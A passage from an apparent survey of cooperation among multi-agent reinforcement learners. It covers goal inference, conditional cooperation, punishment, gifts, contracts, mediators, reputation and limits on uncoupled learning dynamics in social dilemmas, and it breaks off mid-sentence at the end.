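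They tested this in a game where two agents share 20 turns to collect coins of three colours. Each agent has a secret colour, and both receive the same reward, which is the sum of the squared numbers of coins collected in their two colours, minus the squared number collected in the third. Collecting 4 and 3 coins in the agents' colours and 1 in the third earns 16 + 9 − 1 = 24. An agent that works out its partner's colour early can collect those coins too. Agents that used themselves as a model of their partner did better than agents with no model of the partner and agents that only predicted the partner's next action.

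The method assumes that two agents with the same goal behave alike. This is reasonable for copies trained together, but less so for agents from different developers. The coin game also has only three possible goals, and the agents have no incentive to conceal theirs. Raileanu and colleagues also report gains in a competitive game, though the set of possible goals was known there too.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, apply goal inference to social dilemmas. A goal in their method, HOP, is something a co-player might be heading for, such as a stag or a hare. HOP works at two levels:

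1. Within an episode, it updates its beliefs about each co-player's goal by Bayes' rule. A neural network, trained on past episodes, supplies the probability of each action given each goal.
2. Between episodes, it moves its starting belief towards the goal that the co-player actually pursued. If old and new evidence count equally, one episode of hunting the stag raises an even belief to 0.75.
3. To choose an action, it draws a set of goals for the co-players from its beliefs and searches ahead on the assumption that they are pursuing those goals. It repeats this several times and favours actions with a high average return.

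Huang and colleagues tested HOP in grid versions of Stag Hunt and Chicken. They report that within a few episodes it adapted to unfamiliar co-players better than LOLA, prosocial agents and several other methods, and that it earned high rewards in self-play. HOP never sees the co-players' rewards. But an agent that knows its partner is heading for a hare can't tell from that alone why. The partner may prefer hares, or it may want the stag and doubt that anyone will help.

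### Same behaviour, different interests

This ambiguity extends to repeated games. A prosocial agent and a selfish agent playing tit-for-tat can both cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. An observer could tell them apart only if something changed, for example if the players learned which round was the last. The strength of a preference is also hard to infer from behavior. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how consistently the agent favors the better action. If one action is worth 2 more than the other and β = 1, the agent chooses it 88% of the time. The probability is the same if the difference is 1 and β = 2, so an observer who does not know β cannot tell from these choices how strong the preference is.

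A partner may also mislead on purpose. In Chicken, an agent that chooses the best response to its beliefs will swerve once it is convinced that the other driver never will. With the payoffs used earlier, the other driver then gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get if both swerved. A driver who would swerve to avoid a crash therefore has a reason to look reckless, just as a selfish player may gain by imitating tit-for-tat. The better an agent is known to be at adapting, the more its partner can gain by pretending to be a different type. Players in Raileanu and colleagues' coin game have no such incentive because they share a reward.

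### Responding without inferring goals

Some methods skip the question of what a partner wants and make the agent's cooperation conditional on what the partner does. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, the 2017 paper by Lerer and Peysakhovich that found constant defection to have a large basin of attraction, also proposed a remedy. Their algorithm, amTFT, extends tit-for-tat to Markov games, where no single move counts as defection:

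1. Before the game, it trains a cooperative policy by rewarding simulated agents for their total return, and a selfish one by rewarding each for its own.
2. During the game, it plays the cooperative policy and estimates how much the co-player gains at each step by departing from that policy.
3. When these gains add up to more than a set threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the co-player loses more than it gained.
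4. It then returns to cooperation.

Compared with mutual cooperation, a co-player in the prisoner's dilemma above gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so amTFT would need two. The agent doesn't have to guess the co-player's interests during play, but only because the designer already used the co-player's rewards to train the policies and estimate its gains.

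Peysakhovich and Lerer's *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017) describes an agent that tracks only its own average reward and does not need to watch its co-player. The agent cooperates while this average stays above a threshold and defects when it falls below. The threshold is set between what the agent would earn if both cooperated and what it would earn by cooperating with a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, those values are 3 and 0, so the threshold might be 1.5. Against a constant defector, the agent gets 0 in the first round, switches to defection and never averages more than 1 after that, so it loses only one point compared with defecting from the start.

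This simplicity makes the agent exploitable. If a co-player defects in slightly fewer than half of the rounds, the agent's average stays just above 1.5, so it keeps cooperating while the co-player averages almost 4. A higher threshold would limit this, but would also make the agent punish partners for bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that judging by outcomes works poorly when defection rarely does harm but the harm is severe, because it can then take a long time for the agent's rewards to show how the partner is behaving. Judging the partner's actions, as amTFT does, works better in those cases.

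Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, combine the two ideas. Each agent trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would most reduce the agent's reward. If the network gives the co-player's actual action a higher probability than random choice would, the agent treats it as defection and may impose a fine, which is larger for more harmful actions. The agent also checks whether past fines worked, and punishes only a quarter of the time if defection failed to fall in three of the last four periods.

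They tested the method in four games, including grid versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt. The table gives the group's total reward, before fines and the cost of imposing them, for the full method and for versions with one part removed:

| Version | Coins | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Without the harm predictor | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
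| Without the adjustment for failed fines | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Recognising harm was therefore essential, while cutting back on failed punishment made almost no difference to these totals. Cutting back might save the punisher money, but the totals don't include those savings. It also matters most against a partner that doesn't respond to fines, but here every agent used the same method and learned alongside the others.

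Tang and colleagues' proof that the agents learn to cooperate depends on this too. In a game where five players can each put 1 into a pool that is tripled and shared equally, a player who contributes gets back only 0.6 of that 1, a loss of 0.4. If the four others each fine a player who doesn't contribute, contributing becomes the better choice once each fine exceeds 0.1. A single punisher would have to impose a fine of more than 0.4. The researchers also set the fines to offset what a defector could gain, which an agent could not do without knowing something about its co-players' rewards.

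### Adapting without being exploited

Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham asked what an agent should achieve against opponents it knows nothing about. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), they proposed three criteria, each of which an agent should come close to meeting after enough rounds:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent from a chosen class, it earns as much as the best response would.
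- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it earns what it would in a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone.
- **Safety:** against anyone at all, it earns at least the most it can guarantee itself.

The target class serves the same purpose as a list of types, and the safety criterion limits the damage if the list is wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, the safe payoff is 1. An agent that cooperates once to test its partner loses 1 if the partner always defects, so over 100 rounds its average falls only to 0.99. An agent that defects once to see whether its partner will tolerate it can lose far more, because if the partner plays grim trigger, the agent loses 2 in every later round. No agent can guarantee a best response to every opponent, because finding out which opponent it has may rule out the best outcome.

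The criteria also allow extortion. Against the extortioner with χ = 3 described earlier, always cooperating earns 1.91, which is more than the safe payoff or any other reply. If the target class includes fixed extortioners, an agent has to give in to them to satisfy the first criterion. Weis and colleagues' adaptable agent gave in to extortion for the same reason. An agent could instead refuse any deal that leaves it too small a share. Refusing would reduce its payoff against an extortioner that never changes, but might increase it against one that is still learning. To choose, the agent would need to know whether the co-player can learn, and the co-player's past moves may not reveal this.

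In *Cooperating with Machines* (2018), Jacob Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two moves. S++, an algorithm they built that both makes demands and accepts offers, had the best overall record. It computes a set of strategies from the game's payoffs. With some, it proposes a division of the gains and punishes a co-player that departs from it. With others, it follows the co-player's lead or secures the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the co-player does. S++ keeps using a strategy while its earnings meet an aspiration level, which it adjusts with experience, and tries another when they don't.

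S++ did not reliably reach cooperation with people, but people playing each other often failed as well. Crandall and colleagues then let the players exchange messages from a fixed set, including proposals, complaints about betrayal and threats to retaliate. With messages, S++ cooperated with people about as well as people did with each other. Two copies of the algorithm did better than two people, partly because the algorithm always kept to what it had proposed. Crandall said that about half of the human players lied at some point.

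S++ can therefore play with unfamiliar partners without assumptions about what they are like, but it needs their payoffs, because it calculates its proposals from the payoffs of both players. HOP and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's HBA don't need the partner's payoffs, but they do need a designer who can list the partner's possible goals or ways of acting.

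## The case for changing the rules of the game

The approaches so far change what agents value, how they learn, whom they train with or what they believe about a partner. An alternative is to leave the agents as they are and change the game. Strangers with opposed interests trade every day because contracts, courts and reputations make cheating unprofitable, whatever the traders are like. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design.

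*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) argues that blending agents' rewards makes the game, rather than the agents, more cooperative. It holds that agents with separate interests cooperate only when they reach an equilibrium that is good for the group. If the game has no such equilibrium, new rules can create one.

### Gifts and learned incentives

The smallest change is to let an agent give some reward to others. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) added a gifting action to a version of Commons Harvest with ten deep Q-learners. Under its zero-sum rule, the giver loses what it gives. Under two other rules, the agent gives from a separate budget, which either is fixed or grows as the agent collects apples.

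Ordinary agents and agents with gift budgets both went through a slump in training, between about 1,500 and 3,500 episodes, when they stripped the orchard of apples. Agents with zero-sum gifts mostly avoided the slump and reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes earlier, though all the groups ended at about the same level. Agents could also tag each other out of the game for 25 steps, and those with zero-sum gifts learned to do this sooner. This left fewer agents picking apples, which may explain the faster progress better than generosity does.

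Gifts can't solve a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because whatever the others do, an agent earns more by making the same move and keeping its reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, use this to prove that zero-sum gifts don't change the equilibria of a one-round game if players don't randomise. They found gifts useful in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Gifts early in training make it less risky to hunt stag when the other player doesn't, so more pairs learn to hunt stag together.

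A gift can still benefit the giver if it changes what the recipient learns. But this benefit usually arrives many episodes later, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed an agent called LIO to deal with this delay:

1. An incentive network takes in the agent's observation and the others' actions, and outputs a reward for each of them, up to a set maximum.
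2. The others update their policies, using their own rewards plus these incentives.
3. Everyone plays again. The agent adjusts its incentive network to raise its own reward in the new episode, minus the cost of the incentives it gave in the first.

LIO is therefore a form of opponent shaping that works by giving rewards to other agents. Yang and colleagues tested it in Escape Room, where an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever, which loses that agent 1. The best possible total for two agents is 9. Pairs of LIO agents came close to this because one agent rewarded the other for pulling the lever. Ordinary policy-gradient agents ended with a negative total, and those with a simple gifting action succeeded only in some runs. In a two-player Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

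Agents can also use payments to exploit others. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, a LIO agent paid an ordinary learner to cooperate and defected against it. Against a defector, cooperating earns only 1 less than defecting, so a payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to induce cooperation but leaves the recipient hardly better off than under mutual defection. LIO also needs a lot of information about its co-players, since even the decentralised version uses their observations, actions and rewards.

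### Binding contracts

A contract commits agents to the payments. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts in which one agent proposes transfers of reward that depend on what the agents do. If all the others accept, the transfers apply for the rest of the game. The agents can still take any action, but they can't avoid the payments.

Suppose two players of the usual prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) sign a contract under which a lone defector pays an amount τ to the cooperator:

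| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | τ, 5 − τ |
| **Defect** | 5 − τ, τ | 1, 1 |

With a transfer of τ, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − τ, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if τ exceeds 2. Cooperating against a defector earns τ, which is more than the 1 from defecting if τ exceeds 1. So if τ exceeds 2, cooperating is better whatever the co-player does. Both players have a reason to sign, because each will get 3 instead of 1 and neither will have to pay.

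Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all agents observe the full state, one agent makes the proposal and the range of contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium with credible threats gives the highest possible collective return. But the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the example, the co-player gets 1 if it refuses, so the proposer can demand a signing fee of 2, which leaves the co-player with 1 and the proposer with 5. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, because the guarantee no longer holds. A designer can cap the transfers, though this may lower the collective return.

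They tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In Clean Up, the contract set a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. In Commons Harvest, it set a charge of up to 10 for picking an apple with few others nearby. The agents first trained under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each was worth, then learned which to propose and accept. In these two games and a traffic game, agents with contracts nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained on the total return, and better than agents with gifts. The exception was Commons Harvest with two agents, who had so much room that they hardly competed.

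The traffic game shows why transfers matter. An ambulance loses 100 for every step of delay and the cars in front of it lose 1. Giving way is better for the group but worse for the cars, so selfish drivers will do it only if the ambulance pays them.

### Private information

To choose τ, the players need to know how strong the temptation to defect is. Suppose one agent's temptation T is secretly 7 instead of 5. The transfer must then exceed 4 to make this agent cooperate. A contract written for T = 5, with τ = 2.5, fails because the agent earns 4.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. The other agent still does best to cooperate and gets 2.5.

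The agent's temptation, T, is private information, meaning it matters to the deal but only the agent knows it. Asking the agent doesn't help, because it earns more if the others believe that T is 5.

The players could set a very high transfer. At τ = 10, cooperating is better for anyone with a temptation below 13, and no transfers are made as long as everyone cooperates. But a player who defects by mistake loses 10, and learning agents make many mistakes while they explore. A high transfer may also prevent defections that raise the players' total payoff. With a temptation of 7, a lone defector and its co-player get 7 between them, compared with 6 from mutual cooperation.

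Hidden values cause more trouble when cooperation requires a payment. Suppose agent B wants to pay agent A to clean the river. Cleaning costs A an amount c, which only A knows, and is worth v to B, which only B knows. A should clean whenever v exceeds c. But A can get a better price by overstating c, and B by understating v, so they may fail to agree even when the deal is worthwhile.

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure avoids this problem entirely. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

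- There is one buyer and one seller, and both care only about their average gain.
- Each knows its own value. The two values are independent draws from continuous distributions that both sides know.
- The ranges of possible values overlap, so the deal may or may not be worthwhile.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the deal happens exactly when it is worthwhile, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider contributes money.

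One scheme gives both sides a reason to report honestly. B pays c, the cost that A reports, and A receives v, the value that B reports. Neither can improve its own price by lying, because its report affects only whether the deal goes ahead. But if v = 0.7 and c = 0.4, A receives 0.3 more than B pays, and somebody else has to supply the difference. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages 1/6, and no other efficient scheme that both sides would join needs less. Without a subsidy, the best procedure makes a deal only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. It misses the deals with smaller gains but captures about 84% of the total possible gains.

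The theorem covers every way of bargaining, so agents with hidden valuations can't avoid the loss by learning to bargain better. They can avoid it only if one of the theorem's conditions fails. For example, if everyone knows that cleaning is worth at least 0.6 to B and costs A at most 0.4, a fixed price of 0.5 always leaves both better off. The prisoner's dilemma with a high transfer is a similar case, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection however large their temptations to defect are.

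### Mediators

A mediator can deal with a hidden temptation without any payments. In the version by Ivanov and colleagues, each agent either chooses its own move or commits, letting the mediator move for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both commit and defects for an agent that commits alone. An agent that defects against a committed co-player therefore gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get by committing. If the co-player doesn't commit, committing and defecting earn the same. An agent can't exploit a committed co-player, so it doesn't matter whether its temptation is 5 or 7.

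Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside two selfish learners. The agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without the mediator. When it was available, each agent committed to letting it act on the agent's behalf about 96% of the time, and the mediator cooperated for them in about 98% of the cases where both had committed.

Larger groups have a free-rider problem. Suppose three agents can each put 1 into a pool that is doubled and shared equally among all three. A naive mediator maximises the total payoff of the agents that commit to it, so it contributes on their behalf once two have committed. Those two then gain 1/3 each. The third gains 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining, so it stays out.

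The researchers therefore trained a second mediator with added constraints, under which committing must pay at least as well as staying out. If this mediator contributes for a pair only 75% of the time, the outsider expects 1 and no longer gains by staying out. In training, it learned a probability of 77%. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Number of agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
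|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

Longer commitments also helped. In a ten-turn version with three agents, the constrained mediator achieved 0.48 when agents could leave after any turn and 0.99 when they committed for the whole game.

A mediator that maximises the agents' total payoff may favour some agents over others. In one asymmetric game, the agents could get 2 each by cooperating, or the second could give up its whole payoff so that the first got 5. The naive mediator usually chose the sacrifice, and the second agent stopped committing. The constrained mediator chose the sacrifice about 40% of the time, which left the second agent with an average of 1.2, just above the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

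### Partner choice and reputation

Agents that can choose their partners can punish a defector by leaving it. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each per round, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5, and an agent without a willing partner earns 1. Compared with cooperating, a defector whose partner leaves gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every round it spends alone. But if it can always find a new victim, it earns 5 every round, so partner choice among strangers works only if they can find out how an agent has behaved.

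If each new partner learns of the defector's record with probability q and then refuses to play, the defector averages 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q. An agent that cooperates with cooperators earns 3, so defecting earns less once q exceeds one half. A defector that can take a new name after every round resets q to zero.

Letting agents choose their partners may not be enough, since selfish learners formed no pairs in Prisoner's Buddy. Grouping agents by their past behaviour worked in the experiments on evolved preferences, but the experimenters measured cooperation and matched the agents. Outside a simulation, someone else would have to keep the records and stop agents from falsifying them. Records are also harder to interpret when agents are unsure how far their interests agree.

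### Punishment and changing rewards

Agents that can't leave may be able to fine each other, as inequity-averse agents did in Commons Harvest. Fining usually lowers the punisher's own reward too, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. In most tests of the adaptive method by Tang and colleagues, the punisher lost as much as its target. The researchers also varied the two losses separately in their five-player public goods game. In theory, agents in that game cooperate once each fine exceeds 0.1, but the trained agents needed a larger margin. With a fine of 0.3 they always learned to cooperate, even when the punisher lost 1.4, but with a fine of 0.2 they did so only if the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

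Cutting back on fines that didn't work mattered more against fixed opponents than when all the agents were learning. Against a co-player that always defected, the agent issued fines often at first and then less, while a version without this adjustment kept fining it. In a version of the game that allowed partial contributions, players received the full fine for contributing nothing, 79% of it for contributing 0.1, and 70% for contributing 0.2.

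Another way to encourage punishment is to reward agents for it. In the coin game, two agents trained with one such method ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

Fixed fines and gifts depend on the size of the rewards at stake. In the coin game, Tang and colleagues set the fine at 1.1 because a coin was worth 1. If coins came to be worth 5, the same fine would be too small. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, propose a method called DRIVE that adjusts automatically:

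1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own. The agents then learn from these adjusted rewards.

If one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, it sends 5, and the cooperator, which has been averaging 0, replies with −5. The adjusted rewards are 0 for the defector and 5 for the cooperator, the reverse of their original rewards. Cooperating is then better whatever the co-player does. This holds even if the temptation is 7 or all the rewards are ten times larger.

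Altmann and colleagues ran DRIVE 20 times in each of four games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, coin games with two and four players, and Commons Harvest with 12. Rewards followed one of four patterns over 4,000 rounds of training: they grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, jumped to ten times it and then rose in steps, or swung up and down. The first three patterns hardly affected DRIVE. When rewards swung up and down, cooperation dipped as they came close to zero but soon recovered. A rival method in which agents exchange fixed tokens worth 1 did about as well as DRIVE when rewards were constant, but cooperation fell in nearly every test with changing rewards. LIO maintained cooperation only in the four-player coin game.

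In these tests, all the agents' rewards changed in the same way at the same time. DRIVE compares one agent's rewards directly with another's, so it also needs them to be in the same units.

### Who enforces the rules

The main objection to this approach is that researchers assume the hardest parts are already solved. Agents learn how to respond to the rules, but the simulator enforces them.

| Rule | What it adds to the game | What somebody must ensure |
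|---|---|---|
| Gifts and LIO | Payments between agents | That payments arrive |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on actions | That breaches are visible and the defector pays |
| Mediators | The option of handing over one's moves | That agents can't take their moves back |
| Partner choice and reputation | The option of refusing a partner | That records are honest and identities stable |
| Punishment | Fines | That agents can't avoid them |
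| DRIVE | Reports about rewards | That agents report truthfully and use the adjusted rewards |

Christoffersen and colleagues' agents can't break a contract, because the transfers are part of their rewards, and Ivanov and colleagues' agents can't pretend to commit. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies in DRIVE could lead to unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. DRIVE has another weakness if its adjustments affect only training and no real payment is made. A selfish owner could let its agent send honest reports but train it on the original rewards, so that it learns to defect. Its partner would learn to keep cooperating, because its adjusted reward for being exploited is 5, but would actually earn 0.

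Defenders of changing the rules can reply that people also rely on enforcement they didn't invent. Companies, for example, don't learn contract law by trial and error before they trade. The owners of software agents could use the same courts, or pay deposits to a third party that automatically gives the money to the injured party after a breach. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that cryptography might one day replace a central mediator. One institution can also serve many agents whose designs nobody controls, whereas a social preference has to be built into each agent separately.

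This reply works best when a breach is easy to define and the agents deal in money. In Commons Harvest, Christoffersen and colleagues had to decide what counted as overpicking, and they wrote a different kind of contract for each game. A simulator can also move reward directly between agents, while a real owner can only offer money and may not know how much would compensate the other side. Better rules can make honesty worthwhile, but when it is uncertain whether a deal benefits both sides, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that someone must subsidise it or some mutually beneficial deals won't happen.

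## How much must an agent know about the others' rewards?

Contracts, opponent shaping and social preferences are easier to use when agents or their designers can see the co-players' rewards. But the agents' owners may keep these rewards private, so it matters how well agents can cooperate without knowing them.

An independent learner's rule is uncoupled, meaning that it does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Some Q-learners have learned to cooperate this way, but only under favourable conditions. Game theorists have asked whether any uncoupled rule works across games in general.

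### A limit on uncoupled rules

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a large class of uncoupled rules must sometimes fail. In their model, each player continuously adjusts its strategy. The adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoff function, but not on anyone else's payoff function. The theorem also makes these assumptions:

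- The adjustment is smooth, involves no chance, and depends only on current strategies, not on earlier play.
- Every game in question has exactly one Nash equilibrium.
- A successful rule must lead to that equilibrium from every starting point in every one of these games. Near the equilibrium, it must also pull the players back after a small disturbance.

Hart and Mas-Colell don't assume that players are rational, or even that they try to raise their payoffs. The only obstacle to reaching equilibrium is a lack of information about the other players' payoffs. A rule that could use everyone's payoffs could calculate the equilibrium and move the players straight towards it.

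One of their proofs uses a game with three players who each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds gets *a* for choosing heads and 1 for choosing tails, and a player who fails gets 0. In the only equilibrium, all three randomise. If *a* is 1 for everyone, each chooses heads half the time. If player 3's *a* changes, player 1's equilibrium probability of heads becomes *a*/(1 + *a*), because player 1 has to keep player 3 indifferent between heads and tails. The proof then runs as follows:

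1. Suppose player 3's *a* is 1.5. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses heads 60% of the time and the others 50%. A successful rule must leave player 1 there.
2. Now suppose player 3's *a* is 1, but the players happen to be using the same strategies. Player 1 should return to 50%. But its own payoffs and everyone's strategies are the same as in step 1, so an uncoupled rule again leaves it at 60%.
3. The same holds for smaller deviations and for the other two players. Near the equilibrium, no player corrects its own deviation while the others are at 50%.
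4. Consider the 3 × 3 matrix that records how each player's adjustment responds to a small change in each player's strategy. By step 3, its diagonal entries are all zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. To pull the players back after every small disturbance, the rule would need eigenvalues whose real parts are all negative, and these could not add up to zero.

This argument works with arbitrarily small changes in the payoffs, so the rule fails even if it only has to handle games very similar to this one. Hart and Mas-Colell also prove the result for two players with a continuous range of strategies.

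The theorem does not explain why learners defect. Uncoupled rules can reliably reach equilibrium in some kinds of game, including two-player zero-sum games, where a player can infer its opponent's payoffs from its own, and games that players can solve by ruling out inferior strategies. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is a game of the second kind, and its equilibrium is mutual defection.

Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. A traffic light is such a signal for two drivers at a crossing.

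### Adding chance and memory

The theorem does not rule out rules that use chance or remember earlier play. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled rules can succeed when they do both. If a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, remembering two rounds is enough to reach one with probability 1.

For example, under one simple rule, a player repeats its move if nobody changed moves over the last two rounds and its own move was a best response. Otherwise it chooses at random. Once the players happen to play the same equilibrium twice in a row, they all keep playing it.

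Such a search can be very slow. If ten players have two moves each and only one of the 1,024 combinations is an equilibrium, random play takes about a million rounds on average to reach it twice in a row. The Nash equilibrium the players find may also be bad for all of them.

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, aim for the highest total payoff instead. Their agents see only their own actions and payoffs. Each remembers a usual action and the payoff it brought, and is either content or discontent. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a small number ε, each round works like this:

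1. A content agent repeats its usual action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another. The constant c must exceed the number of agents. A discontent agent chooses at random.
2. If a content agent's action and payoff are the same as usual, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the agent adopts the new action and payoff u as its usual ones. It becomes content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

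Higher payoffs therefore make agents more likely to settle on an outcome. The chance that n discontent agents all settle on an outcome in the same round is ε^(n−W), where W is their total payoff, so they are most likely to settle on the outcome with the highest total. When one agent tries something new, the change in the others' payoffs usually makes them discontent, and the search starts again.

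Marden and colleagues prove that as ε approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time at outcomes with the highest total payoff, even if these are not Nash equilibria. The proof requires every group of agents to be affected by the rest. For any fixed ε, the agents still leave these outcomes from time to time. Menon and Baras (2013) say the original algorithm lacks convergence guarantees and set out to provide them in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*.

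The prisoner's dilemma shows how long this can take. Suppose we divide the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by slightly more than 5 to fit the required range. With ε = 0.00001, both agents cooperate more than 80% of the time in the long run. But each content agent experiments less than once in ten billion rounds, so if the pair first settles into a pattern where one exploits the other, it stays there for billions of rounds. With ε = 0.01, each content agent experiments about once in ten thousand rounds, but both cooperate only a little over half the time.

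The rule also assumes that every agent follows it. Marden and colleagues' main example is a wind farm, where turbines affect each other's wind in ways that engineers poorly understand. The turbines have one owner, who wants to maximize total power. If they had separate owners, an owner would have a reason to replace its agent whenever the best outcome for the group was not an equilibrium. *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) looks for efficient outcomes among the equilibria, which removes that reason but leaves only mutual defection in the one-round prisoner's dilemma.

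Some rules that use only an agent's own payoffs also protect it against selfish partners. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, analyse an algorithm that learns to cooperate with copies of itself in a social dilemma without exposing itself to exploitation. The algorithm uses satisficing, which means settling for a payoff that is good enough. If two players each want at least 2.5 in the prisoner's dilemma above, only mutual cooperation satisfies them both.

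### Not knowing whether interests conflict

An agent may not even know whether its interests conflict with its co-player's. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a two-player public goods game. Each player has 4 coins to keep or contribute. The game multiplies the shared pool by a factor f and splits the result equally, so a contributor gets back f/2 for each coin.

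If f is above 2, each player earns more by contributing, whatever the other does. If f is between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If f is below 1, contributing reduces the players' total payoff, and both do best to keep their coins.

Orzan and colleagues trained ten independent deep Q-learners with values of f between 0.5 and 3.5. In each training period, two randomly chosen agents played 200 rounds. In the uncertain version, each agent saw f plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2, which is large given that the values of f span only 3.

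The researchers then tried two remedies. One was a reputation, good or bad, that each agent could see. An agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with partners in good standing and defecting against the others. The second was an intrinsic reward, equal to the payoff the agent would get against a partner that behaved as it did. This made up 90% of the agent's reward. The table gives the share of choices that were contributions:

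| f | No uncertainty | Uncertainty | With reputation | With intrinsic reward | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% |

The fall in contributions from 98% to 40% at f = 3.5 is the clearest harm, because contributing is in both players' interest there. Some of the fall is unavoidable, since a selfish agent with a single noisy reading of f should contribute only if the reading is above 2, and the error pushes it below 2 about 23% of the time. But the agents contributed much less than 77% of the time, so uncertainty also seems to have made learning harder.

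The fall at f = 1.5 is harder to interpret because contributing there costs a selfish agent money. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the networks may have carried over behavior from games with higher values of f. Simpler Q-learners, which kept a separate estimate for each of four values of f, learned to defect at 1.5 even without uncertainty.

Both remedies restored some cooperation, but they also increased contributions in games where contributing was wasteful. An agent that imagines a partner making the same choice gains by contributing whenever f exceeds 1, so the intrinsic reward makes it more generous in general. The agents still became better at telling the games apart. The gap between contributions at f = 3.5 and f = 0.5 rose from 31 percentage points with uncertainty alone to 53 with both remedies.

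The gap grew further when half the pool consisted of fixed agents that followed the reputation rule. With these agents and both remedies, contributions were 15% at f = 0.5, 71% at 1.5 and 91% at 3.5. Reputation therefore helped agents that didn't know how far their interests agreed, but only with a system that used the true value of f to assign reputations. That system left reputations unchanged when f was below 1.

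### Judging others by one's own rewards

Social preferences normally require an agent to see the others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, from October 2026, replaces those rewards with the agent's own guesses. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions but only its own rewards. It then does the following:

1. It learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
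2. It applies this model to each co-player's observations and actions, which estimates what it would have earned in the co-player's place.
3. It puts these estimates into an ordinary social preference, such as prosociality or inequity aversion.

In the main experiments, each agent is rewarded only for its own apples, but all the agents have the same reward function, in which an apple is worth 1. An agent that learns what it wants has therefore also learned what the others want. Although the agents don't need to observe each other's rewards, their interests aren't unknown.

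The researchers tried two ways of using the estimates. One adds the social preference to the agent's reward, as earlier methods do. The other leaves the reward alone and changes the policy gradient. For a prosocial agent, it replaces the agent's own advantage with

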